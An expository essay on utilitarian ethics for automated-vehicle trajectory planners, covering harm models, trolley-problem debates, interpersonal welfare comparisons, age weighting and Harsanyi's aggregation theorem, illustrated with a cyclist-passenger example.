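# Total welfare and the distribution of harm in automated driving

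## The choice a driving system makes and the rule of greatest happiness

An automated vehicle is a car, bus or truck whose software does some or all of the driving. Sensors track the surroundings, a prediction program estimates where other road users will go next, and further software works out how to steer and brake. Most of these decisions put nobody in noticeable danger. But occasionally every available manoeuvre puts someone at risk, and the people who wrote the software have already determined who it will be, perhaps years earlier.

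Under utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, a driving system should take the manoeuvre that does the least total harm. This rule is easy to state and gives nobody special treatment. But even a small total may fall almost wholly on one person, and much of the argument about the rule concerns whether and how a designer should correct for that. The philosopher John Broome has written at length on how to value the distribution of good and harm across people, and his work provides some of the tools for addressing this question.

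Better engineering will make these moments rarer but will not eliminate them. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) follows the transport researcher Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin in pointing out that cars are heavy and fast, so they could not always stop in time even on roads without human drivers. Handing control back to a person often fails too, because people react slowly. Nyholm compares a car with no plan for crashes to the Titanic without lifeboats.

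### How a planner picks a path

The software that matters here is the trajectory planner, which scores possible paths for the vehicle and selects one. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner together with its code. It works in four steps:

1. From the car's present state, the planner generates a batch of candidate trajectories. For each one it calculates a risk for every road user nearby: the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do to that person.
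2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a fixed ceiling of risk drops to a lower level, so the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous.
3. It computes a cost for each candidate in the best level available. Normally the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination (the formula for the risk part comes later, with the tests of the planner). If no valid candidate exists, only risk counts.
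4. The car follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step, and the planner starts again.

The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) solves directly for the best path instead of sampling candidates. The moral position is the same, because both designs use a single number to measure how bad a path is, and the car takes the path with the lowest number. To combine different people's risks into one number, the designer has to set a rate at which one person's risk trades against another's, and leaving a person out of the score sets that rate at zero.

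The choice affects how the car drives. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested their planner in 683 simulated traffic scenarios under three settings. The "egoistic" setting scored only the risk to the automated car, the "altruistic" setting only the risk to everyone else, and the "collective" setting the average of the two. In one scenario, where the car had to turn left at a T-junction, it turned before another vehicle arrived under the egoistic setting, but stopped to let that vehicle pass under the other two. Across all the scenarios, switching from egoistic to collective scoring raised the automated car's own risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the score for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the automated car.

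These figures need care because the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed tracks and did not react to the automated car, and the scores are the software's own estimates, not recorded injuries. A planner built to minimise collective risk is also expected to do well on that measure, so the shift in who bears the risk is the more informative result.

Geisslinger and colleagues write that motion planning distributes risk "at least implicitly", so a designer cannot avoid the choice by not scoring risk. A car that drifts thirty centimetres towards the cycle lane to keep clear of a truck moves some risk from its passenger to the cyclists, even if its code contains nothing about cyclists. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared a planner that does not score risk with two that do. Judged by the hundred highest risks in each group of road users, the planner without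 a risk term did worse for every group.

### Three people and three manoeuvres

Suppose an automated car is carrying one passenger along a two-lane road. A cyclist ahead swerves round a pothole into the car's path, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane with only a driver inside. Nobody has done anything wrong. Well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes, is on a scale from 0 to 10, and all three people start at 10.

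The planner has three options. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the cyclist hard and nobody else is hurt. If it edges over while braking, it hits the cyclist less hard, but the violent manoeuvre injures its passenger. If it crosses into the opposite lane, the cyclist is hurt slightly less still, but the collision with the oncoming car injures both the passenger and the other driver.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total well-being | Total harm |
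|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 8 |
| Edge over | 5 | 6 | 10 | 21 | 9 |
| Cross over | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

Harm here means the loss of well-being a person suffers in the crash, so the cyclist who ends at 2 has suffered a harm of 8. The numbers are not based on crash data and serve only to make the options differ. Braking has the smallest total harm, crossing over has the most equal result, and edging over lies between them. For now, the example also treats the outcome of each manoeuvre as certain, although no real planner can predict outcomes exactly. Probabilities come in later.

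### The Greatest Happiness Principle

Bentham set out the principle of utility in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). By this principle, we approve or disapprove of every action according to its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of the party whose interest is in question. When that party is a community, Bentham took its interest to be "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". By July 1822 the principle was also called the greatest happiness principle, and Bentham explained in a note that the word "utility" points less clearly to pleasure and pain than "happiness" does.

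The best-known wording is from Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863), which holds that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" and wrong as they tend to produce the reverse. By happiness Mill meant pleasure and the absence of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jeremy Bentham* quotes Bentham's early slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". The slogan is less exact, because the option that makes the most people happy may not produce the most happiness. The 1822 note omits "the greatest number" and refers to the happiness of everyone concerned.

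The principle bundles together four claims, and a person can hold some of them without the rest.

*Happiness is what matters.* Who owns the lane or who paid for the car counts only through its effect on how people's lives go. The structure of the theory does not depend on Bentham and Mill's view that a good life is a pleasant one. Broome (2002), in *Modern utilitarianism*, defines utilitarianism as doing whatever brings about "the greatest amount of good", which leaves open what the good is. The levels in the table can therefore represent well-being on any account that allows a single scale. It is hard to see how a scale from 0 to 10 would record Mill's own belief that some pleasures are so superior in quality that no quantity of a lower one could make up for them.

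Bentham's sum gives every member of the community the same weight. Mill is explicit that the test is "the greatest amount of happiness altogether" and not the happiness of the person acting. The passenger therefore gets no extra weight for being the manufacturer's customer. A planner that counted only the cyclist would cross over, since that gives the cyclist 6, the highest level the cyclist can reach. In this example, a planner that counted only the passenger would brake in lane, and so would one that counted everyone equally, so an observer could not tell from the manoeuvre which of these two planners the car was using.

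*Amounts add up.* Philosophers use the term aggregation for combining different people's gains and losses into one overall judgement, and adding is the simplest way to do it. Compared with braking in lane, edging over leaves the cyclist 3 better off and the passenger 4 worse off. The total is 1 lower, so braking is the better choice under the rule. This sum does not depend on how well off each person would be if the car braked, which is 2 for the cyclist and 10 for the passenger. The main objections to the rule start from that point, and a later section discusses them.

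*The best total is the right choice.* This claim goes from calculating totals to what the car ought to do. Someone could accept that braking gives the highest total and still deny that the car ought to brake, for instance because the cyclist has a right that a sum cannot override. A planner that followed the claim would execute the trajectory that minimizes its cost function, regardless of anything else.

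### When most welfare means least harm

Bentham and Mill wrote about promoting happiness, whereas engineers write about reducing harm. Bentham thought the difference merely verbal: adding to a person's pleasures "comes to the same thing" as diminishing that person's pains. For a single crash a line of algebra supports him. Let *w*ᵢ be person *i*'s level before the crash and *w*ᵢ(*a*) the level after manoeuvre *a*. The harm to that person is *h*ᵢ(*a*) = *w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ(*a*). Summing over everyone gives

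Σ *h*ᵢ(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ − Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*).

In the example, Σ *w*ᵢ is 30 whatever the car does. Total harm is therefore always 30 minus total well-being, so the manoeuvre with the least total harm also has the most total well-being.

This works only if the starting levels and the people are the same under every option, and if the account includes everything that affects anyone's well-being. The last condition often fails outside the example. For instance, a car that never leaves the garage harms nobody on the road, but its owner loses the use of it for getting to work. Geisslinger and colleagues note that driving at all means accepting some residual risk of collision. A machine that avoids every risk ends up standing still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Scoring crash harm alone would give a planner a reason to keep the car still, so a planner that maximised total welfare would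 also have to count the value of the journey.

The two aims can also diverge when the choice concerns a whole fleet. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues found in surveys that people want other people's cars to minimise overall harm but would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. Nyholm argues that if automated cars are much safer than human drivers, and people will use them only if they are promised protection, a utilitarian might recommend passenger-protecting cars, because wider use would prevent more deaths than the protective setting would cause. Whether those conditions hold depends on markets and safety records, but the argument shows that the best rule for one crash may differ from the best policy for a whole fleet. It therefore matters whether the planner, the manufacturer or the regulator makes the choice. This question does not arise in the running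 example, where only the three people's levels are at stake.

### The dispute over trolley cases

Cases like the cyclist's derive from a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on the main track and kill five workmen or steer onto a side track and kill one. In the versions written for cars, the vehicle has two options with known consequences, and the interests of the people affected conflict. The running example has three options but otherwise fits this description. Many people who work on automated vehicles think such cases are a distraction.

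Goodall has urged the field to move from trolley problems to risk management, in which the designer lists the possible outcomes of each manoeuvre, multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability, and compares the sums. This approach applies well beyond emergencies. How much room a car leaves when it passes a pedestrian is a decision about risk, and a car makes thousands of such decisions for every crash. Nyholm and Jilles Smids had similarly argued that trolley cases admit only a few morally relevant facts, set aside who is responsible for the danger, and assume certainty where a programmer has only probabilities.

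*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the relevance of trolley problems and responds to four arguments against it.

The "Not Going to Happen Argument" is that real cars will not face such dilemmas. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich reasons that a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision can usually avoid the dilemma, while a car fast enough to be trapped in one has too little control to decide anything. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports Rebecca Davnall's further argument that, if the brakes work, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Keeling grants for the sake of argument that the dilemmas never occur, but denies that this makes them irrelevant. No gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave. Similarly, an idealised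 case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it makes a moral difference.

Keeling gives an example that tests the rule of least harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The automated car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the rest. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, and concludes that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. A convinced utilitarian can reject this intuition, but must then defend ramming the motorcyclist. The comparison with physics is weaker than the example, because physicists can measure how far real gases depart from the ideal one, and ethics has no comparable measurement. Keeling himself calls it only a "not unreasonable hope" that the results carry over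 to real cases.

In the simple version of the "Moral Difference Argument", trolley cases are irrelevant because they omit things that matter in real crashes, such as who caused the danger or what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling agrees that trolley cases cannot give the whole answer, but argues that the facts they include are still relevant even if other facts are too. In the more serious version, reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decision under risk, in which the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest sum. Trolley cases help to fix the values, and the probabilities are a separate matter. In the running example, uncertainty would attach probabilities to rows such as (2, 10, 10) without changing how good or bad each row is. The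 reply relies on a very broad notion of an outcome, which includes facts about how it came about. Whether even this notion can capture an unfair spread of chances is a harder question, which belongs with the treatment of risk.

Keeling concedes most to the "Impossible Deliberation Argument". Himmelreich observes that trolley cases suggest explicit rules, whereas much modern software learns its behaviour through neural networks. Keeling calls the objection decisive against using trolley cases as instructions for how a car should crash, partly because a real car will not know how many people are involved or what their chances of survival are. He still defends the cases by distinguishing a procedure for deciding from an account of what makes a decision right. Engineers can use such an account to judge a design without programming it into the car. Keeling may have conceded too much about the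 engineering. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues uses a neural network to predict other people's movements but scores the trajectories with an explicit cost function, which can include a moral weighting. A system that runs a single trained network from camera to steering wheel has no such function to which engineers could add the weighting.

Finally, according to the "Wrong Question Argument", the matter is political. People disagree about morality, so Himmelreich wants a compromise that society can broadly accept. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that this is enough, since a society might agree on something immoral. He also takes "social choice" in the economists' sense, as a formula that turns individual preferences into a collective ranking. Nyholm notes that Himmelreich meant something looser, closer to democratic deliberation, so this part of Keeling's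 reply only partly addresses Himmelreich's argument.

Nyholm was once sceptical of the comparison with trolley cases, but now finds it at least indirectly useful because listing the differences helps identify what matters in real crashes. He would use it alongside other methods. Goodall's position is closer to Nyholm's than the slogan of moving away from trolleys suggests, since he too values thought experiments as stress tests for a proposed rule. The table of three manoeuvres can serve as such a test. It doesn't specify what a car should do, but any scoring rule a designer proposes has to rank its rows, and the designer can then be asked to defend the ranking to the cyclist.

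## Measuring the harm to each person

The table of three manoeuvres lists how well off each person ends up, but a planner has to calculate such numbers from sensor data many times a second. Its designer first has to decide what the numbers measure.

### What to count

Bentham's unit was happiness, and he measured a pleasure or a pain by its duration and intensity, neither of which a car's sensors can detect. Well-being is a broader unit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats health as only one part of it. The same broken leg can therefore harm one person more than another, since a roofer loses months of work and a translator may lose a week. A utilitarian wants to measure harm by well-being, but the car would have to know how each person lives to do that.

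Deaths are much easier to define, but a count of deaths leaves out the injuries of people who survive. If the cyclist in the example lives through all three manoeuvres, each scores zero and the count gives no reason to choose between them. Death is also hard to predict. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) write in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that current methods cannot tell in advance whether a road user will die or survive with serious injuries.

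Life-years measure each death by how long the person would otherwise have lived. Quality-adjusted life-years also weight each year by the person's health, so they can account for a lasting disability. Both measures require an estimate of the person's age, and the quality-adjusted one also requires an estimate of their health.

Some economists put a monetary value on a life, which would let a planner compare injuries with property damage. The 2021 paper rejects using such values to weigh people against property, on the ground that this would violate human dignity under German constitutional law. The Munich planner's harm score excludes property damage.

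That planner uses injury severity instead. The usual measure is the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which grades a person by their worst injury. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes a scale from 1 for minor to 5 for life-threatening, and "MAIS3+" means grade 3, a serious injury, or higher. The scale leaves out fear, lost income and the grief of relatives, and someone with three serious fractures gets the same grade as someone with one. It is useful mainly because crash investigators already record it alongside speeds and vehicle types, so engineers can fit a curve that predicts the grade.

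The prediction can use only what the car detects before impact, which according to the 2021 paper is the type of road user (and so a rough mass and vulnerability), the difference in speed and the angle. The car does not detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or whether they have seat belts and airbags. Bentham's sum would count all twelve people in a minibus, but the planner gives one risk value to each road user it detects, so the minibus counts once, like a car with only a driver.

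### From masses and speeds to a chance of serious injury

The harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues first estimates how much the collision changes each party's velocity. For road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, whose directions of travel differ by an angle α,

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α).

The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction in front is each party's share of that speed. If the two move off together after the impact, conservation of momentum makes this share equal to the other party's share of the total mass.

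Suppose the car in the running example weighs 1,400 kg and is still doing 40 km/h when it hits the cyclist. The cyclist and bicycle weigh 100 kg together and are crossing its path at 15 km/h and an angle of 60 degrees. The relative speed is √(1,600 + 225 − 600) = √1,225 = 35 km/h. The two changes of velocity are then

- cyclist: 1,400/1,500 × 35 ≈ 32.7 km/h
- car: 100/1,500 × 35 ≈ 2.3 km/h

The car and the cyclist exert equal force on each other, but the cyclist has a fourteenth of the car's mass, so the cyclist's velocity changes fourteen times as much. If two cars of equal mass had collided at the same relative speed, each car's velocity would have changed by 17.5 km/h.

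The model then converts the change of velocity into harm with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area)).

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of US crashes kept by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *H* is the estimated probability of a MAIS3+ injury. Rearranging the formula gives *H*/(1 − *H*) = exp(*c*₁Δ*v* + *c*_area − *c*₀), so every extra km/h of Δ*v* multiplies the odds of serious injury by the same factor. The term *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Hits on the driver's side look worse in the records because the driver's seat is always occupied, while the seat beside it is often empty. They corrected *c*_area for this, since the planner would otherwise have been biased toward hitting the passenger's side.

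The model has separate curves for people inside vehicles and for people without that protection, which puts the cyclist at a second disadvantage. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fitted similar curves to German crash data, and the cyclist curve was higher throughout and rose more sharply than the car curve.

An older formula helps to separate the effect of mass from the effect of protection. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) gives a car occupant's risk of death in a frontal crash as (Δ*v*/71)⁴, with Δ*v* in miles per hour. At the car's Δ*v* of 2.3 km/h, the risk is about one in six million. At the cyclist's 32.7 km/h, a car occupant's risk would be about 0.7 per cent, or some 38,000 times as high, because of the difference in mass alone. The cyclist has no seat belt or crumple zone, so their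 actual risk is presumably higher still.

The planner's risk score for each road user is the chance of a collision multiplied by *H*, the chance that the collision seriously injures them. The score is therefore the chance that this road user will be seriously injured, and adding the scores gives the expected number of seriously injured road users. Minimising this sum is reasonable, but it is not the same as maximising total well-being.

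The harm model also omits injuries that happen without a collision. In the running example, edging over hurts the passenger because the manoeuvre is violent, but the model would put the passenger's harm close to zero. Edging over would then score better than braking in lane, because the car would hit the cyclist less hard. The planner's comfort term does penalise hard acceleration, but it doesn't apply in an emergency.

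Change of velocity also misses some of the danger of heavy vehicles. If a 14-tonne lorry replaces the car, the cyclist's change of velocity rises only from 32.7 to 34.8 km/h. Yet *Cyclist Injury Severity in Spain* used a statistical model of police records to estimate that cyclists had a 23.9 per cent chance of death or serious injury in collisions with heavy goods vehicles, compared with 10.1 per cent in collisions with cars. Some of that difference may come from where and how fast lorries drive. But Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, found that heavy vehicles were more likely than cars to injure pedestrians seriously at low speeds. The underside of the vehicle caused 20 per cent of pedestrians' worst injuries in the heavy-vehicle collisions, compared with 6 per cent in those with cars. A formula based on changes of velocity does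 not account for being run over. It also omits the height of the bonnet, which Monfort and Mueller (2025) studied together with impact speed in 202 crashes in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*.

These gaps can spread because other developers reuse the equations. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the equations in a system that learns to drive by trial and error in simulation.

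### Comparing one person's harm with another's

Adding harms assumes that a unit of harm is the same size for each person, which it may not be. If each of the passenger's units is worth only half of one of the cyclist's, the totals change and edging over becomes the best option. Alternatively, the units might match but the passenger's scale might start in the wrong place, so that the passenger's true level is 5 lower in every row.

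| Manoeuvre | Total as given | Total with the passenger's units halved | Lowest level as given | Lowest level with the passenger 5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 22 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge over | 21 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Cross over | 18 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

Lowering the passenger's level reduces every total by 5, so their order stays the same. But under maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person fares best, the choice changes from crossing over to braking in lane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that adding up welfare requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, whereas maximin requires levels to be comparable.

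Many economists have doubted that either comparison is possible. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, traces the modern doubt to Lionel Robbins in the 1930s and proposes a middle position, in which some comparisons between people hold and others stay open. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, had already shown that even weak assumptions of this kind can rule out most of the options. In the running example, suppose we know only that nobody's unit is worth less than half or more than twice anybody else's. Compared with edging over, crossing over leaves the cyclist 1 unit better off and the oncoming driver 4 units worse off, so it is the worse option at any exchange rate within those limits. The choice between braking and edging over stays open, because it depends on whether the passenger's unit is worth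 more than three quarters of the cyclist's.

Injury grades avoid much of this difficulty, since a doctor can grade a stranger's fracture on the same scale as anyone else's. According to the encyclopedia entry, objective goods are likewise easier to compare between people than private feelings. But a designer who adds up injuries still treats a serious injury as equally bad for everyone, which is a moral assumption that crash data cannot test.

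A threshold such as MAIS3+ also merges very different outcomes. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but once the planner adds up its scores, this has the same effect as ranking them equal. In the Spanish figures, 13.1 per cent of the cyclists killed or seriously injured in incidents with motor vehicles died, compared with 3.4 per cent where no motor vehicle was involved. A score based only on "killed or seriously injured" would be the same for a typical case from each group.

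### Worse off in life, or worse off through the crash

Much of the later argument is about giving extra weight to whoever is worse off, which can mean worse off in life as a whole or worse off because of this crash. In the running example, the same person is worse off in both senses because everyone starts at 10. If the passenger instead starts at 5, perhaps after years of illness, and suffers the same losses as before, edging over leaves the passenger at 1 and the cyclist at 5. The passenger is then worse off in life, but the cyclist is worse off because of the crash, since the cyclist lost 5 and the passenger lost 4.

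Philosophers disagree about whether to assess a person's well-being over a whole life or at a particular time. *Well-Being* describes both approaches and cites the philosopher Ben Bramble's argument that only the whole-life assessment is appropriate. His view has some merit here, because a loss of 4 is a disaster for someone whose well-being is at 5 but a setback for someone at 10. A score that covers only the crash records the same harm for both.

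The whole-life reading would require too much personal information. How well a life has gone depends on how long it has lasted, how healthy the person has been and what they could afford, so a planner would need each road user's age, medical history and income to judge who was worse off. A camera may be able to tell a child from an adult, but to learn the rest, the car would have to identify strangers and look up their records in the second before a crash. Few people would accept this as a condition of walking along a street.

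The crash-only reading needs none of this. It treats everyone as starting at the same level, as the running example does, so only their injuries differ. This reading is convenient, but it can also be defended on principle, because the car is responsible for the harm it causes and has no mandate to even out people's lives. But a designer who adopts it should admit that "the worse off" now means the people a manoeuvre would hurt most, who may be fortunate in every other respect.

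### Age and remaining years

Age is the personal fact a car could most plausibly estimate, and there is a serious case for using it. Killing a 20-year-old with sixty years left to live destroys more well-being than killing an 80-year-old with ten, so a utilitarian who counts the two deaths equally has measured the harm wrongly. The whole-life reading of "worse off" also supports giving more weight to the 20-year-old's death, since the 20-year-old has had far less life.

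That agreement does not extend to chronically ill people. They lose fewer quality-adjusted years by dying and so count for less in the total, but on the whole-life reading they are already worse off and should count for more. Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) make a related objection to quality-adjusted life-years, that the measure systematically favours the young and healthy. They also point out that the German ethics code for automated driving rules out decisions based on age.

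That rule rests on the idea that each person has one life to lose, and that having fewer years left does not weaken their claim to keep it. Defenders of life-years can answer that age differs from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so counting life-years treats people alike over their complete lives. This is a good reply for people born after the change to life-years, but not for those who are already old at that point, because they would bear the extra risk without having had the extra protection when they were young.

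Older people have fewer years left to lose, but they are more likely to be seriously injured when hit. *Bridging the gap*, by Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, studied 6,576 cyclists hit by cars in Germany and found the highest risk of serious injury among the elderly. The pedestrian study found the same for the oldest pedestrians. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain impact has a 10 per cent chance of killing a 20-year-old and a 30 per cent chance of killing an 80-year-old. Measured by expected deaths, hitting the older person is three times as bad. If the younger person has sixty years left and the older person ten, the expected loss is 6 life-years for the younger and 3 for the older, so by that measure hitting the younger person is twice as bad.

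A designer could therefore use age to predict injury without using it to value lives. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age from both. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists age among the influences on pedestrian injury but holds it fixed, to simplify the modelling and the ethics. An injury curve for the average adult understates the danger to old pedestrians, so the planner will give them too little protection. On the other hand, scoring people by their fragility shifts harm towards sturdier people, an objection that comes up again in the case of the motorcyclist's helmet.

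The 2021 paper also argues that these questions are obsolete for a planner because a car cannot predict injuries precisely enough for them to arise. This is a weak reason to leave age out, since it holds only while sensors and injury models remain crude. The models are already improving. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) describes injury models that include a person's age, sex and size relative to the vehicle. Waymo presents them as tools for evaluating a driving system in simulation and comparing it with human drivers, and does not say that they control the car. An age-sensitive model used this way could show that a fleet passes too fast near a care home, and the manufacturer could then lower the speed there for everyone without the software estimating any pedestrian's age.

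## The case for choosing the smallest total harm

In the running example, the rule of least total harm implies that the car should brake in its lane. The cyclist then suffers all 8 units of harm, though the next-best option would cause only one more unit in total. Anyone who defends the rule therefore has to justify this to the cyclist, who would have been much better off if the car had edged over.

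### Equal concern

One argument for choosing the smallest total harm is that the alternatives give the passenger's harm less weight than the cyclist's. Edging over spares the cyclist 3 units of harm but adds 4 for the passenger, so a designer who prefers it must count each of the cyclist's units as worth more than 1.33 of the passenger's. Compared with braking, crossing over spares the cyclist 4 units but adds 4 each for the passenger and the oncoming driver, so a designer who prefers it must count the cyclist's units at more than double. The passenger can fairly ask what justifies the lower weight. If the units are the same size, it seems to mean that the passenger's well-being matters less because it is the passenger's, which utilitarians regard as favouritism.

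This is a good argument against favouring a particular person or group, but it does not quite show that harms should simply add up. A rule shows favouritism if swapping two people's positions changes its verdict. The smallest-total rule passes this test, because (2, 10, 10) and (10, 2, 10) have the same total. Maximin also passes, since the lowest level is 2 either way. So does a rule that gives extra weight to anyone at a low level. A designer who uses that rule can tell the passenger that the discount does not depend on who they are, and that they would get the same extra weight if they were at level 2. Counting every person equally is compatible with all three rules, so the utilitarian needs the stronger claim that every unit counts equally.

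Bentham and Mill did little to support the stronger claim. As Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but never explained why summing was right. Mill did not even say explicitly that he meant a sum.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) used premises about choice under risk to argue that total welfare is the sum of each person's good. None of those premises mentions adding one person's good to another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Their example involves two people who receive fruit, but the same reasoning applies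 to a cyclist and a passenger.

The theorem is about prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. There are three premises:

- *Each person's good fits expected utility theory.* Every outcome has a number, the person's utility, and one prospect is better for that person than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
- *Overall good fits expected utility theory.* The same holds for the ranking of prospects from the moral point of view, with a moral utility for each outcome.
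- *Ex ante Pareto.* If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. ("Ex ante" means judging people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.)

Expected utility theory follows from four axioms. Any two prospects can be compared. If one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Adding the same chance of some other prospect to both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better. Finally, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be outweighed by a gain.

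Comparisons with gambles determine the utility numbers. The cyclist's death has a utility of 0, and the cyclist's escape without injury has a utility of 1. An injury has a utility of 0.6 if, for the cyclist, suffering it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of escaping unhurt and a 40 per cent chance of dying. The passenger's scale works the same way. On the moral scale, the value *V* is 0 if both people die and 1 if both escape unhurt.

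Now compare two tosses of a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Both are injured | Both die |
| Second toss | Cyclist is injured, passenger dies | Cyclist dies, passenger is injured |

1. Each person has the same prospect in both tosses, a half chance of injury and a half chance of death. By ex ante Pareto, the two tosses are equally good.
2. The moral value of each toss is the average of its two outcomes, and the outcome in which both die has a value of 0. So ½*V*(injured, injured) = ½*V*(injured, dead) + ½*V*(dead, injured). Doubling both sides gives *V*(injured, injured) = *V*(injured, dead) + *V*(dead, injured). The value of the joint outcome has now split into one part for each person.
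3. In the first of these parts the passenger dies whatever happens to the cyclist, so only the cyclist's prospects matter. If the injury has utility *c* for the cyclist, it is as good for the cyclist as a chance *c* of escaping unhurt. By ex ante Pareto again, *V*(injured, dead) = *c* × *V*(unhurt, dead). Call that last value *a*. The same reasoning for the passenger, whose injury has utility *p*, gives *V*(dead, injured) = *p* × *b*, where *b* is the value of *V*(dead, unhurt).
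4. Therefore *V*(injured, injured) = *ac* + *bp*.

The moral value of the outcome is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. If those utilities are *c* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.8, and each has a weight of 0.5, the moral value is 0.7. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend this reasoning to larger groups.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. The first toss gives both people the same fate, while the second always leaves one dead and the other alive. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may well prefer the first toss, even though it improves nobody's chances, and would then have to reject one of the premises. That dispute belongs with the discussion of risk.

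The weights *a* and *b* can still differ. A manufacturer could count its passenger ten times as heavily as the cyclist and satisfy all three premises. But the "egoistic" setting that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated violates ex ante Pareto because it gives no weight to other road users. If two paths are equally safe for the car, it scores them equally even when one is far safer for the cyclist, whereas ex ante Pareto requires the planner to prefer the safer one.

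To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a requirement of impartiality, by which an outcome stays exactly as good when people trade levels of well-being with one another. Suppose the cyclist is at 2 and the passenger at 10, and then swap them. Since the two outcomes are equally good, the sums of utilities must match:

*u*_cyclist(2) + *u*_passenger(10) = *u*_cyclist(10) + *u*_passenger(2).

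Rearranging shows that moving from level 2 to level 10 adds as much utility for the cyclist as for the passenger. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so one utility scale applies to everyone and the weights drop out.

### The step from utility to well-being

The theorem adds up utilities, which are derived from preferences among gambles, but the table of manoeuvres lists well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the two may differ. For example, utility might be the square root of well-being, so that each further unit of well-being adds less utility than the one before.

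| Manoeuvre | Sum of well-being | Sum of square roots of well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 22 | 7.74 |
| Edge over | 21 | 7.85 |
| Cross over | 18 | 7.35 |

With square roots, edging over comes out best, and Harsanyi's premises and impartiality all still hold. The theorem alone therefore does not favour braking. It needs a further premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. This says that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person more expected well-being. On this view, an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good for someone as a guaranteed level of 5, whereas on the square-root view it is only as good as a guaranteed 2.5.

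Harsanyi's result is still important without the extra premise. Anyone who accepts the other premises and wants to give extra weight to the worse off must also hold that it is correct to be equally cautious about one's own well-being. A designer who accepts these premises therefore cannot use the square root for dividing harm between people and plain averages for weighing one person's risks.

Broome concedes that Bernoulli's hypothesis looks implausible at first, since it makes a double-or-quits gamble with one's whole well-being as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest in its defence that the other premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical. This is rather weak support, given how natural caution seems when a life is at stake.

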